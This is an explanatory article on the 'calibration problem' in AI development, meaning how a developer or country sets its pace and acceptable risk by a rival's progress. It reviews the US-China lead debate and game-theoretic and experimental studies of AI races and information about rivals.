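# The calibration problem in AI development: setting pace and acceptable risk by a rival's progress

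## The argument that a safe pace depends on a rival's progress

The calibration problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is the problem of deciding how quickly to advance the technology, and at what risk, when the answer depends on what a competitor is doing. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang named the problem in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). They had the United States and China in mind, which are still the main case, but two companies can face the same problem.

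The "frontier" means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, released or not. In April 2026, Toner gave Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as examples in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. A "lead" is how far one developer or country is ahead of another, usually measured in months of progress. If the lead is six months, the follower's best system today performs about as well as the leader's best did six months ago.

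Racing means developing as fast as possible regardless of the state of safety work, while pacing means deliberately holding development to a speed that safety work can match. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that testing a finished model for longer before release is not pacing, because the company's capabilities keep growing in the meantime.

An open-weight model is one that lets anyone download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it processes information. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Publishing the parameters gives every competitor the model and lets outsiders examine it directly, so an open-weight release affects both the size of a lead and how much others know about that lead.

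### The statement of December 2023

Hannas and Chang submitted their comments on 6 December 2023 to the eighth of the Senate's AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, ran the forums with three other senators. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he said the day's subject was long-term risks and "preventing doomsday scenarios". The forums were held in private, and according to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023), lawmakers hoped they would lay the groundwork for legislation in 2024.

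Both authors had managed the Central Intelligence Agency's collection of Chinese scientific material from open sources (publications that anyone can obtain). By 2023 they were tracking Chinese AI at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's page *William Hannas* adds that Hannas held a senior intelligence rank and a doctorate in East Asian languages. Their background makes them credible on what Chinese documents contain. It also means that the remedy they asked for, a national centre to monitor rivals through open sources, would expand their own field.

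Their argument has four steps:

1. Falling behind China in AI would be dangerous.
2. Unsafe AI would be dangerous too.
3. The right speed, and the right amount of risk, therefore depend in part on how quickly China is moving.
4. The United States has no reliable way of knowing how quickly China is moving.

Hannas and Chang consider losing a "first mover advantage" to China as serious as the AI safety problem. They cite China's 2017 national AI plan, which aims to surpass the United States, and China's embrace of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that equals or exceeds human cognitive skills across most tasks. They also cite leading Chinese scientists who want their systems to carry Chinese values. They do not explain what the first mover would gain or how long the advantage would last. This matters because if coming second would do little harm, China's speed should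 hardly affect American decisions.

Analysts disagree about whether China is aiming for AGI. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal and want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. Hannas and Chang take the opposite view. In an interview with Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, they said that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms for AGI interchangeable, so that both sides were "talking the same endgame". That is good evidence of what Chinese researchers mean by the term, but much weaker evidence of how high the Chinese state ranks the goal. Hannas (2023) gave more relevant evidence in *Testimony before the House Committee on the Judiciary*, describing a Beijing institute for general AI, set up in 2020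 with a planned staff of 1,000, whose director compares its mission to China's historic nuclear weapons, missile and satellite programmes. The institute shows that some people in China are seriously pursuing AGI, but it does not settle how high a priority AGI is for the country.

Hannas and Chang take the danger of unsafe AI as given, with little argument, and say they have no solution to it. Helen Toner, who now leads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, has described the danger more forcefully. At her April 2026 hearing, she said that she wanted the American AI sector to stay ahead, but that as things stood the winner of any race between the two countries "is the AI" (CSET, 2026).

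China's speed matters to how fast the United States should go only if falling behind and unsafe AI are both real dangers. If falling behind were the only danger, the United States should go as fast as it can, whatever China does. If unsafe AI were the only danger, the progress of safety work would set the speed, and China's progress would again be irrelevant. When both dangers are real, each month of caution adds some safety but gives up some of the lead, and how much that loss matters depends on how close the rival is. Hannas and Chang say only that the right speed depends "in part" on China, without saying how large that part is.

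They base the claim of ignorance mainly on their own experience in government and on a 2013 national commission, which found that US intelligence agencies mostly ignored adversaries' non-military research. This is evidence that the United States lacked a sustained monitoring effort, but not that American beliefs about Chinese AI were wrong, and the same statement makes several confident judgements about Chinese progress. The claim is best read as a complaint that nobody knew China's speed well or continuously enough to set a pace by it.

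To measure its lead over a rival, a government needs to know its own country's progress as well as the rival's. Toner told the Senate that Congress and the executive branch had little visibility into frontier development inside American companies, which share information about their progress when and how they choose.

### The claim they were answering

Six months before the forum, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, that fear of China should not stop the United States from regulating AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just warned the Senate that regulation might slow American industry and let China make faster progress. They replied that China trailed by years in large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and that Chinese researchers had told them the lag was at least two or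 three years.

The article gave several causes. Chinese developers relied heavily on research published abroad and also depended on American chips. Of the Chinese models analysed, 17 used Nvidia chips and three used Chinese-made ones. Censorship rules forced companies to make their models less useful to keep them politically safe, and a draft regulation would have required them to verify that their training data was true.

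Hannas and Chang summarised this position as the view that the United States was far enough ahead to "slow down temporarily in the interest of safety". That paraphrase is slightly loose, because Toner, Xiao and Ding proposed regulation and doubted that it would slow American innovation at all. Both positions still rest on the premise that a lead of years leaves room for caution. Hannas and Chang attacked that premise, writing that nobody could say how long the lead would last and giving four reasons for calling it tenuous.

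Hannas and Chang argued that China follows rapidly. They cited a 2022 CSET study that identified ten major Chinese efforts to reach AGI through large language models, with parameters in the tens to hundreds of billions. Parameter counts are poor evidence of how closely China follows. Toner, Xiao and Ding had already described WuDao 2.0, a Chinese system with ten times the parameters of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose total was inflated because it combined the predictions of several models. Hannas and Chang had stronger evidence in a 2023 study by Ding and Xiao themselves, which concluded that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the Western state of the art.

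Later events supported Hannas and Chang's objection that a real lead can be short-lived. By 2026 Toner was explaining to the Senate how Chinese companies managed to "fast-follow" American ones. That year, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* collected estimates of the gap that ranged from three to nine months. The estimate of two or three years may still have been right when it was made.

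Hannas and Chang also argued that China does not need the best models to win. They followed Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote *AI Superpowers* and holds that applications matter more than the best algorithms and that China excels at building them. Lee had just launched his own language model, Yi, which used the architecture of Meta's Llama. This argument is in tension with the rest of Hannas and Chang's case. If a country can win from behind the frontier, then slower progress at the frontier should hurt the United States less than they fear, provided that American companies build good applications.

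Their next reason was that China can acquire what it lacks, whether by copying published models or by theft. That September, Hannas had listed for the House committee legal routes such as joint laboratories, co-authored papers and recruitment programmes, alongside hacking and the work of insiders. Hannas added in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Small Business & Entrepreneurship* (July 2025) that the American lead had shrunk "to the point where theft matters". Such transfers certainly make the lead less secure. But Toner, Xiao and Ding had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same dependence, comparing China's developers to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably lose speed if the leaders eased off. Whether an American slowdown would let China overtake or would slow China too is one of the main disputes in the subject.

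The last reason was that large language models may not be the only way to reach AGI. China was funding research into methods that need far less data, including AI modelled on the brain, for which Hannas counted about 30 laboratories and centres. A breakthrough there would not show up in comparisons of language models. No such breakthrough has yet changed the balance, and the Chinese systems that surprised American companies in the following years, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3, were large language models. One remains possible, and this reason is the hardest of the four to check from outside.

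### How fast to go, and what risk to accept

Hannas and Chang defined the calibration problem as "how quickly to run and at what risk", which combines two decisions. Pace is how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Accepted risk is the chance of disaster the developer will tolerate at that pace, and it shows in choices such as how long to test a system, how well to guard it against theft, and which test results are bad enough to stop the work. Going faster usually means accepting more risk, since it leaves less time for testing. But a developer can also reduce its risk without slowing its research, for example by spending more on security, and a slow developer can still be careless.

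China's record counts against the assumption that any constraint on AI must make a country fall behind. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that China had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time. The case is a limited guide for Washington, because many of the Chinese rules concerned what AI systems may say, and following is easier than leading.

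Both decisions require knowing where the rival is now, how fast it is moving, and how cautious it is. In setting its pace, the leader can use the rival's position to measure its lead and the rival's speed to estimate how long that lead will last. Caution matters because a rival that stops to deal with its own dangers will not use all the time the leader gives up. In deciding how much risk to accept, the leader can use position and speed to estimate how likely the rival is to arrive first if the leader holds back, while the rival's caution determines how bad that would be. The leader has the strongest reason to accept more risk when a careless rival is about to overtake it, and a much weaker reason when that rival is careful.

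Hannas and Chang discuss China's caution least, though they do want the United States to "know when to engage if the adversary takes risks". That caution is also hard to judge. In a speech at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open-source AI and also called for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems, according to The Wire China. Such speeches show that Chinese leaders recognise the dangers, but they are little evidence of how a Chinese laboratory behaves when a test goes badly.

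A hypothetical example shows the effects of misjudging a rival's progress. Suppose a developer wants to stop for six months of safety work before training its next system, while its rival keeps moving at the usual speed. If the rival is twelve months behind, the developer can do all the work and still be six months ahead. But if the developer wrongly believes the rival is only three months behind, it cuts the work to under three months to keep its lead and takes an unnecessary risk. If it makes the opposite mistake, believing the rival is twelve months behind when the gap is only three, it stops for the full six months and ends up three months behind. How much that matters depends on the rival. The developer may lose mostly money and influence if the new leader is careful, but falling behind a reckless one may be as bad as causing an accident itself.

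### Rival countries and rival companies

A country's lead is the lead of its best developer. If one American company slows down, another can overtake it without changing the national lead over China. A single company therefore has to watch its nearest competitor, which is often another American company, while a government that makes rules for all its companies has to watch foreign ones. The remedies also differ, because Congress can bind every American developer at once but no authority can bind both the American and Chinese governments.

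People often conflate the rivalry between companies with the rivalry between countries. A company that says "we cannot slow down because of China" may be describing pressure from other U.S. companies. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that Silicon Valley is pursuing superintelligence, while China's strategy gives priority to long-term development. If that is right, China's speed is a poor guide for any one company's decisions. But even if the U.S. government could slow all its companies together, it would still have to consider how much of the national lead the slowdown would use up.

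### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until 2026 this was largely an argument about what the United States might do if it wanted to slow down. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reported that American officials delayed the public release of the newest models for several weeks that summer because they feared hackers would get hold of them. In August Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described the frontier as "sort of paused", though no formal agreement required anyone to slow down. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow their rate of advance, and Altman and Elon Musk voiced similar views. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relayed House Speaker Mike Johnson's reply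 that a moratorium would forfeit the American edge over China. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, had already argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A lead of that size can equally be a reason for using a month or two of it for safety work. Choosing between these readings requires facts about China's speed and caution that Hannas and Chang had said the United States lacked.

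## Turning a known lead into a pace

Suppose the United States knew how quickly China was moving, and suppose China would keep the same speed whatever the Americans did. The United States would still have to decide how much of its lead to use for safety work and how quickly to use it. A company watching its nearest competitor faces the same decision. In practice a rival's speed probably depends somewhat on the leader's, since followers learn from leaders, but holding it fixed makes the basic trade-off easier to see.

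### How much time a lead buys

If a leader is six months ahead and slows to half its rival's speed, its lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 12 months. In that time the leader makes progress that would have taken six months at full speed, so slowing down gives it six extra months for safety work.

Other slowdowns give the same answer:

| Leader's speed, as a share of the rival's | Months until the lead is gone | Leader's progress, in months at full speed | Extra time for safety work, in months |
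|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full stop) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 6 |

In general, if the lead is L months and the leader moves at a fraction f of the rival's speed, the lead lasts L/(1 − f) months. In that time the leader makes fL/(1 − f) months of progress. The difference is always L, so the leader can't gain more time than its lead by slowing down, whatever speed it chooses, unless it lets the rival pass. With a six-month lead, a leader that wants to stay two months ahead can gain only four months, and one that wants to gain more than six has to accept falling behind.

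The leader can choose when to use the extra time. If it stops completely now, it can spend all six months studying today's systems. At 90 percent speed, it gets only about three extra days for each month of progress. It could also continue at full speed until its systems become dangerous and then stop. That would save the whole lead for studying the systems that most need it, provided the leader recognises that moment and is still ahead.

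Extra months reduce risk only if safety researchers learn something in them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts a value on each month of delay for competing companies. It models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The model centers on the hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. An extra month adds safety knowledge that lowers the hazard from every later system, but it also prolongs exposure to the systems already in use, so delay would add risk if safety research taught nothing. In Gan's main example, learning outweighs exposure, and one month of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to roughly 73 percent.

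The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured it. The example also puts three quarters of the hazard in roughly the last three months at full speed. If that is right, a leader has good reason to save much of its lead for the end, although knowledge gained early protects more of the later systems.

Halving a company's speed takes much more than halving its research. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing and that research has diminishing returns. Under those assumptions, a company that cuts research from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. By the same formula, it would have to cut research to about 3.4 percent to take twice as long.

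### Giving up safety for speed

The arithmetic treats the rival's speed as fixed, but a rival can speed up by doing less safety work. The best-known model of this is in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits it as the first formal account of such a race to the bottom. In the model, each team chooses how much of its capability to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the winner's level of safety determines how likely a disaster is. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose system turns out to be safe.

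A two-team case shows how these quantities interact. Let safety run from 0 to 1, and let a team's performance be its capability minus its safety. The winner's safety is the chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with safety 0.6 has a 40 percent chance of causing one. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a safe win by the rival is worth 1 minus enmity, and a disaster is worth 0. Both teams know each other's capability, and the leader wins ties.

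Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety of 0.8, the laggard can win by choosing just under 0.5. Winning that way gives the laggard a payoff of almost 0.5, while losing gives it 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it chooses to win. If the leader chooses 0.6, the laggard has to go just below 0.3 to win, which is worth no more to it than losing (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). The leader can therefore choose safety of at most 0.6 and still win.

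In general, the leader can keep safety as high as its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. When enmity is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows safety of 0.3, the same one-for-one exchange as in the arithmetic of months. The same lead allows more safety when enmity is lower because the laggard has less reason to take a dangerous gamble. Reducing hostility can therefore increase safety as much as extending the lead can.

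Adding a team raises the risk if the new team is close behind the leader. If a third team in the example is only 0.1 behind, the leader's safety level falls to just 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Gan reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a company accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough hazard to make up for the worse odds of winning the market. The required reduction in cumulative hazard is 0.050 with two companies, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four. Under a common rule, the companies would accept a month that removed only 0.0025, and the 18-month period would stretch to 69 months. The size of that gap comes largely from Gan's choice to set the strength of the competition so that three companies would choose to race at the assumed speed.

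### When racing is stable and when pacing is

In the two-team case, each team chooses its safety once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speeds at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety work can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While the more capable firm is above it, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

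Until then, each firm's profit rises at rate α (alpha) with its own capability and falls at rate β (beta) with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races to catch up, the leader slows or stops when that suits it, and two firms that are level at the threshold advance together at speed g. A pattern is stable if neither firm can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. If the hazard is the same at every point above the threshold, the results are:

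- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

To see where these cutoffs come from, let α be 0.5, β be 0.3 and g be 0.5, and measure time in years. If both firms race, their profits grow at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 a year. If both pace, they move at half speed and profits grow at 0.1. Pacing together lowers each firm's profit growth by 0.10 a year but removes the hazard. When the hazard is below 0.10, a firm does better to race even if its rival would have paced.

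The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. The rival's progress reduces the leader's profits either way, so by pacing the leader loses half of its own growth, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 a year. If the hazard is above 0.25, the leader does better by slowing down even without cooperation, at least until the rival catches up.

When the hazard is between 0.10 and 0.25, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose the hazard is 0.15 and the firms discount future profits at 0.3 a year. If both firms pace, the outcome is worth five times a firm's current yearly profit, compared with four times if both race. Each firm would prefer that both pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

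With these illustrative numbers, the cutoffs are high. A hazard of 0.10 means about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster in a year, and 0.25 means about 22 percent. A firm that estimated a 5 percent yearly chance of disaster would race, partly because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to pace.

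The claim that only racing is stable at low hazard also needs qualifying. Two level firms can't pace along the threshold forever in equilibrium at low hazard, because either could guarantee itself a higher payoff by racing. But to rule out every other arrangement, such as a temporary slowdown, the discount rate and the hazard would have to add up to more than 1.7 a year with the numbers above, which is far beyond any ordinary discount rate.

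Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms that pace then give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.10. At a hazard of 0.15, both patterns were stable before, but now only pacing is. Funding safety research can therefore change whether firms are willing to slow down, as well as what they learn when they do.

Fudenberg and Koh also work through a case in which the leader has a small lead and is exactly at the threshold. The threshold again rises at half of full speed. If the leader paces while the follower races, the lead disappears as the table describes. If the follower then paces too, the leader does best to slow down, and both stay safe from then on. If the follower keeps racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's current profit and racing at once is worth 0.3448, about 1.5 percent more, so the leader races.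 To decide whether to slow down, the leader therefore has to know both the size of its lead and what the rival will do after catching up.

A leader can also put off slowing down for too long. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader in this model races forever, because waiting for safety work to catch up would cost too much profit and leave it exposed to the hazard in the meantime.

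All this assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately, and pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. The model is also about companies. Fudenberg and Koh think it might apply to the United States and China, but a government does not weigh disaster against profits as the firms in the model do, and nobody has estimated α and β for a state.

### How people behave in a race

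The models assume that each side calculates its best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

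The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, but could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The data supported neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a 10 percent maximum risk, which differed from the other two by a small to moderate amount, about a third of a standard deviation. The paper's tables show that this group played Unsafe more often, although one figure caption states the opposite.

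The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. After a rival played Unsafe, a player's odds of playing Unsafe in the next round were about 2.3 times as high in a simpler analysis. In a fuller analysis, they were about 1.8 times as high for players who had just played Safe.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. Averaged over all situations, the analysis does not show that people who fall behind take more risks.

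The researchers also found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Players risked only their own winnings, so one player's recklessness could never destroy a rival's. The experiment gives some reason to expect that a visible shortcut by one competitor will encourage others, but it provides little evidence about how the head of an AI company would behave when behind.

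Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and added races with up to five players. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond differently to their opponents and to their position in the race. Some recalled the rules but lost track of the state of the game or miscalculated the payoffs, and presenting the same game in a different form could change their choices. Simulated races of this kind are therefore poor evidence about real ones.

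### How the conclusions change with the assumptions

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would pause work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all economically relevant tasks. Each state either pauses or races, and a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The main variable is the ratio of the catastrophe's harm to the benefit of winning safely, so a value of 2 means the harm would be twice as large as the benefit.

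Their formulas give the thresholds below for two states with equal capability. The size of the prize is how much better it is to win safely than to have the rival win safely, where 1 means the loser gets nothing. Decisiveness is how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. In the formulas, it controls how much a lead or a burst of speed affects that chance, though Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty over whether superintelligence is possible.

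| Assumptions | Cost above which a joint pause is stable | Cost above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prize of 1, high decisiveness | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Prize of 0.7, high decisiveness | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Prize of 1, lower decisiveness | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The three regions from the model of competing firms appear again. In the first row, both states race if the cost is below 1.6, both pause if it is above 8.9, and in between, each does what it expects the other to do. A smaller prize or lower decisiveness makes a pause easier to reach.

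A large lead can make the leader more careful and an agreement harder to reach. In this example, the assumptions of the first row hold, except that one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both behave alike. At a cost of 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, because racing is its best chance of overtaking a cautious leader. Two equal states could keep a joint pause at that cost, but with this lead a joint pause is stable only when the cost exceeds about 3.6.

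These thresholds assume that both states consider catastrophe equally bad, which is unlikely. Suppose two equal states disagree, with one rating the harm at 5 and the other at 1. The more worried state would pause if the other did, but not alone. The other would race either way, so both race. A state therefore needs to know how seriously its rival takes the danger, as well as how far behind the rival is.

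Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because experts, the public and governments worry more about losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes, which show growing concern but not that any government rates the harm from losing control above these thresholds. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is shown to be safe.

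*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone. In its model, two players are ready to deploy artificial general intelligence, and each compares going first with letting the other go first. If the system fails, both suffer the same damage whoever deployed it, so the damage appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

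Suppose that deployment costs 10, that the system is safe with a probability of 80 percent, and that the second player gets nothing. A player then prefers going first once a safe system is worth more than 12.5, since 80 percent of 12.5 is 10. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, deployment brings an expected gain only when a safe system is worth more than 37.5. Between those two values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both players rush to deploy a system that they expect to make them worse off. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. With a loss of 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5.

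The result depends on the assumption that waiting does not make disaster less likely, because the rival will immediately deploy something just as dangerous. That may be true when two players are level, but not when the leader's rival needs another six months. If the leader can use those months to raise the chance of a safe system from 80 to 90 percent, waiting halves the expected damage, and the size of the catastrophe again matters to the leader's decision. This is why the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model respond to the hazard and the players in Tan's do not. A leader at the safety threshold can keep everyone safe by slowing down, but only while its lead lasts.

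Tan also considers players with unequal skill at safety, which the other models here leave out. A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an additional reason to go first, and this reason grows with the size of the catastrophe. In the example with damage of 100, suppose a player rates its own chance of a safe system at 80 percent and its rival's at 70. Going first then prevents expected damage of 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player will deploy a system however low its value. By the same formula, a player that thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to wait. But both players can believe they are the more careful one, and Tan finds versions of this belief in public statements by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

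## How much information about a rival helps, and how fast it must arrive

Knowing more about a rival helps a leader make safer choices if the rival never changes speed, because a developer that misjudges its lead either cuts its safety work short unnecessarily or stops for too long. But rivals react to what they learn about each other, and their reactions can make a race more dangerous than it would be if both knew less. Hannas and Chang took for granted that the United States would make safer choices if it knew more about China, which may not hold once the two countries react to each other.

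### When rivals know each other's capability

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compared races in which every team knows every team's capability with races in which each team knows only its own. They found that the first kind was riskier when enmity between teams was high, according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

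To see why, suppose two teams have enmity of 0.9, each is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 3, and the better performer always wins. As before, full safety lowers a team's performance by one unit. A team that knows only its own capability does best to choose safety equal to that capability divided by 1.9, up to the maximum of 1. Strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway. When both teams know both capabilities, safety depends on the gap between them, and the leader can choose safety equal to its lead divided by 0.9.

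If the capabilities are 2 and 1.9, both teams choose full safety as long as neither knows how close the other is. Once they know, the leader cuts its safety to 0.11, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 89 percent. If the capabilities are 1.4 and 0.5, knowing the rival's capability lowers the risk instead. The stronger team would otherwise cut safety in case its rival was strong, and accept a 26 percent chance of disaster. Once it knows, it can see that it is far enough ahead to be fully safe.

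Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster in this example is 13 percent when capabilities are private and 27 percent when they are public. The danger comes from closely matched pairs when capabilities are public, and from pairs in which both teams are weak when they are private. Closely matched pairs are the bigger problem when capabilities vary widely. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, both teams are weak and cut corners whether or not they can see each other's capabilities. The chance of disaster is then 65 percent when capabilities are private and 63 percent when they are public, so making them public helps slightly.

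### How decisive the race is

The result also depends on the assumption that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the rest of the model but add luck. If two states have performance k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is zero, each state has an even chance of winning. As m grows, the better performer's chance of winning approaches the certainty that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed.

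The table shows how this affects two equally capable states that can see each other. With enmity of 0.9, each state in the model chooses safety of 2/(0.9m), up to the maximum of 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a state 0.1 ahead in performance wins | Chance of disaster between equally capable states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% |
| 50 | 99% | 96% |

When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gives so little advantage that even closely matched rivals don't do it. As luck plays a larger part, discovering a close rival therefore causes less alarm, but discovering a distant one is still calming. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1.44, the open race is safer than the private one when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous above 6.

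At a decisiveness of 6, which is already high, a state that drops all its safety work beats an equally capable and fully careful rival 99.8 percent of the time. So public knowledge does harm mainly in races where caution almost guarantees a loss, though these are the races that worry people most.

Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the race for advanced AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a further version of an existing one, and when developers are confident about what they still have to do. They give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it was spending heavily to finish first.

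Much recent AI progress has come from scaling up methods that developers already understand, which points to high decisiveness. But a race for AI may have no single finish line. If Kai-Fu Lee is right that applications matter more than the best algorithms, a small lead at the frontier decides little. A breakthrough from an unexpected line of research, which Hannas and Chang also worried about, would lower decisiveness because it would be a matter of luck.

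In the model's third information case, states don't even know their own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this case is always at least as safe as the private one, because a state that is equally likely to be ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners would help it. In the example with capabilities from 0 to 3 and a fully decisive race, the chance of disaster falls to zero. They regard this case as a lower bound on what states know, since a real developer knows something about its own technology. But a government that knows little about its own AI companies is partly in this position. Learning more about them could improve its judgment and also make it more willing to take risks.

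Everything so far assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but in AI the eventual loser may also test dangerous systems during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this makes the race more dangerous, because each state bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution, while its rival's carelessness can undo part of the benefit. For two equal states at a decisiveness of 6, the chance of disaster rises from 63 to 80 percent if the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's.

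They also offer two historical cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, gave new priority to a delayed satellite project and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without setting off a race. Neither case fits the model well, so the evidence for the information effect is still almost entirely theoretical. The space race shows that visible progress speeds up a close rival, but it provides little evidence about shared catastrophe because a failed satellite launch endangered hardly anyone outside the programme. South Africa is supposed to illustrate a small gap with a capable leader, yet the rivals in the account are the two superpowers, whose nuclear arsenals were far larger.

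### Watching a rival in secret

Hannas and Chang wanted the United States to learn more about China. That doesn't require an open race, because China need not learn more about the United States. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare only cases in which both sides have the same kind of information, but their formulas for a fully decisive race can be used to work out a one-sided example.

Suppose again that enmity is 0.9. The rival has a capability of 1.2, knows only its own capability and doesn't suspect that anyone is watching. It chooses a safety level of 0.63, which leaves it with a performance of 0.57.

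Suppose the watching side has a capability of 1.5. Without information about the rival, it would choose safety of 0.79 and accept a 21 percent chance of disaster. If it knows the rival's capability, it can predict the rival's performance, raise its safety to 0.93 and still win, which lowers the chance of disaster to 7 percent. In this setting, secret knowledge never makes a leader less safe, because the leader no longer has to guard against rivals stronger than the one it faces.

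The result reverses if the watching side is slightly behind. With a capability of 1.0 and no information, it loses to the rival, whose system has a 37 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it knows how close it is, it can cut its safety to 0.43 and win, which raises the chance of disaster to 57 percent. It would accept defeat only if its capability were below 0.63.

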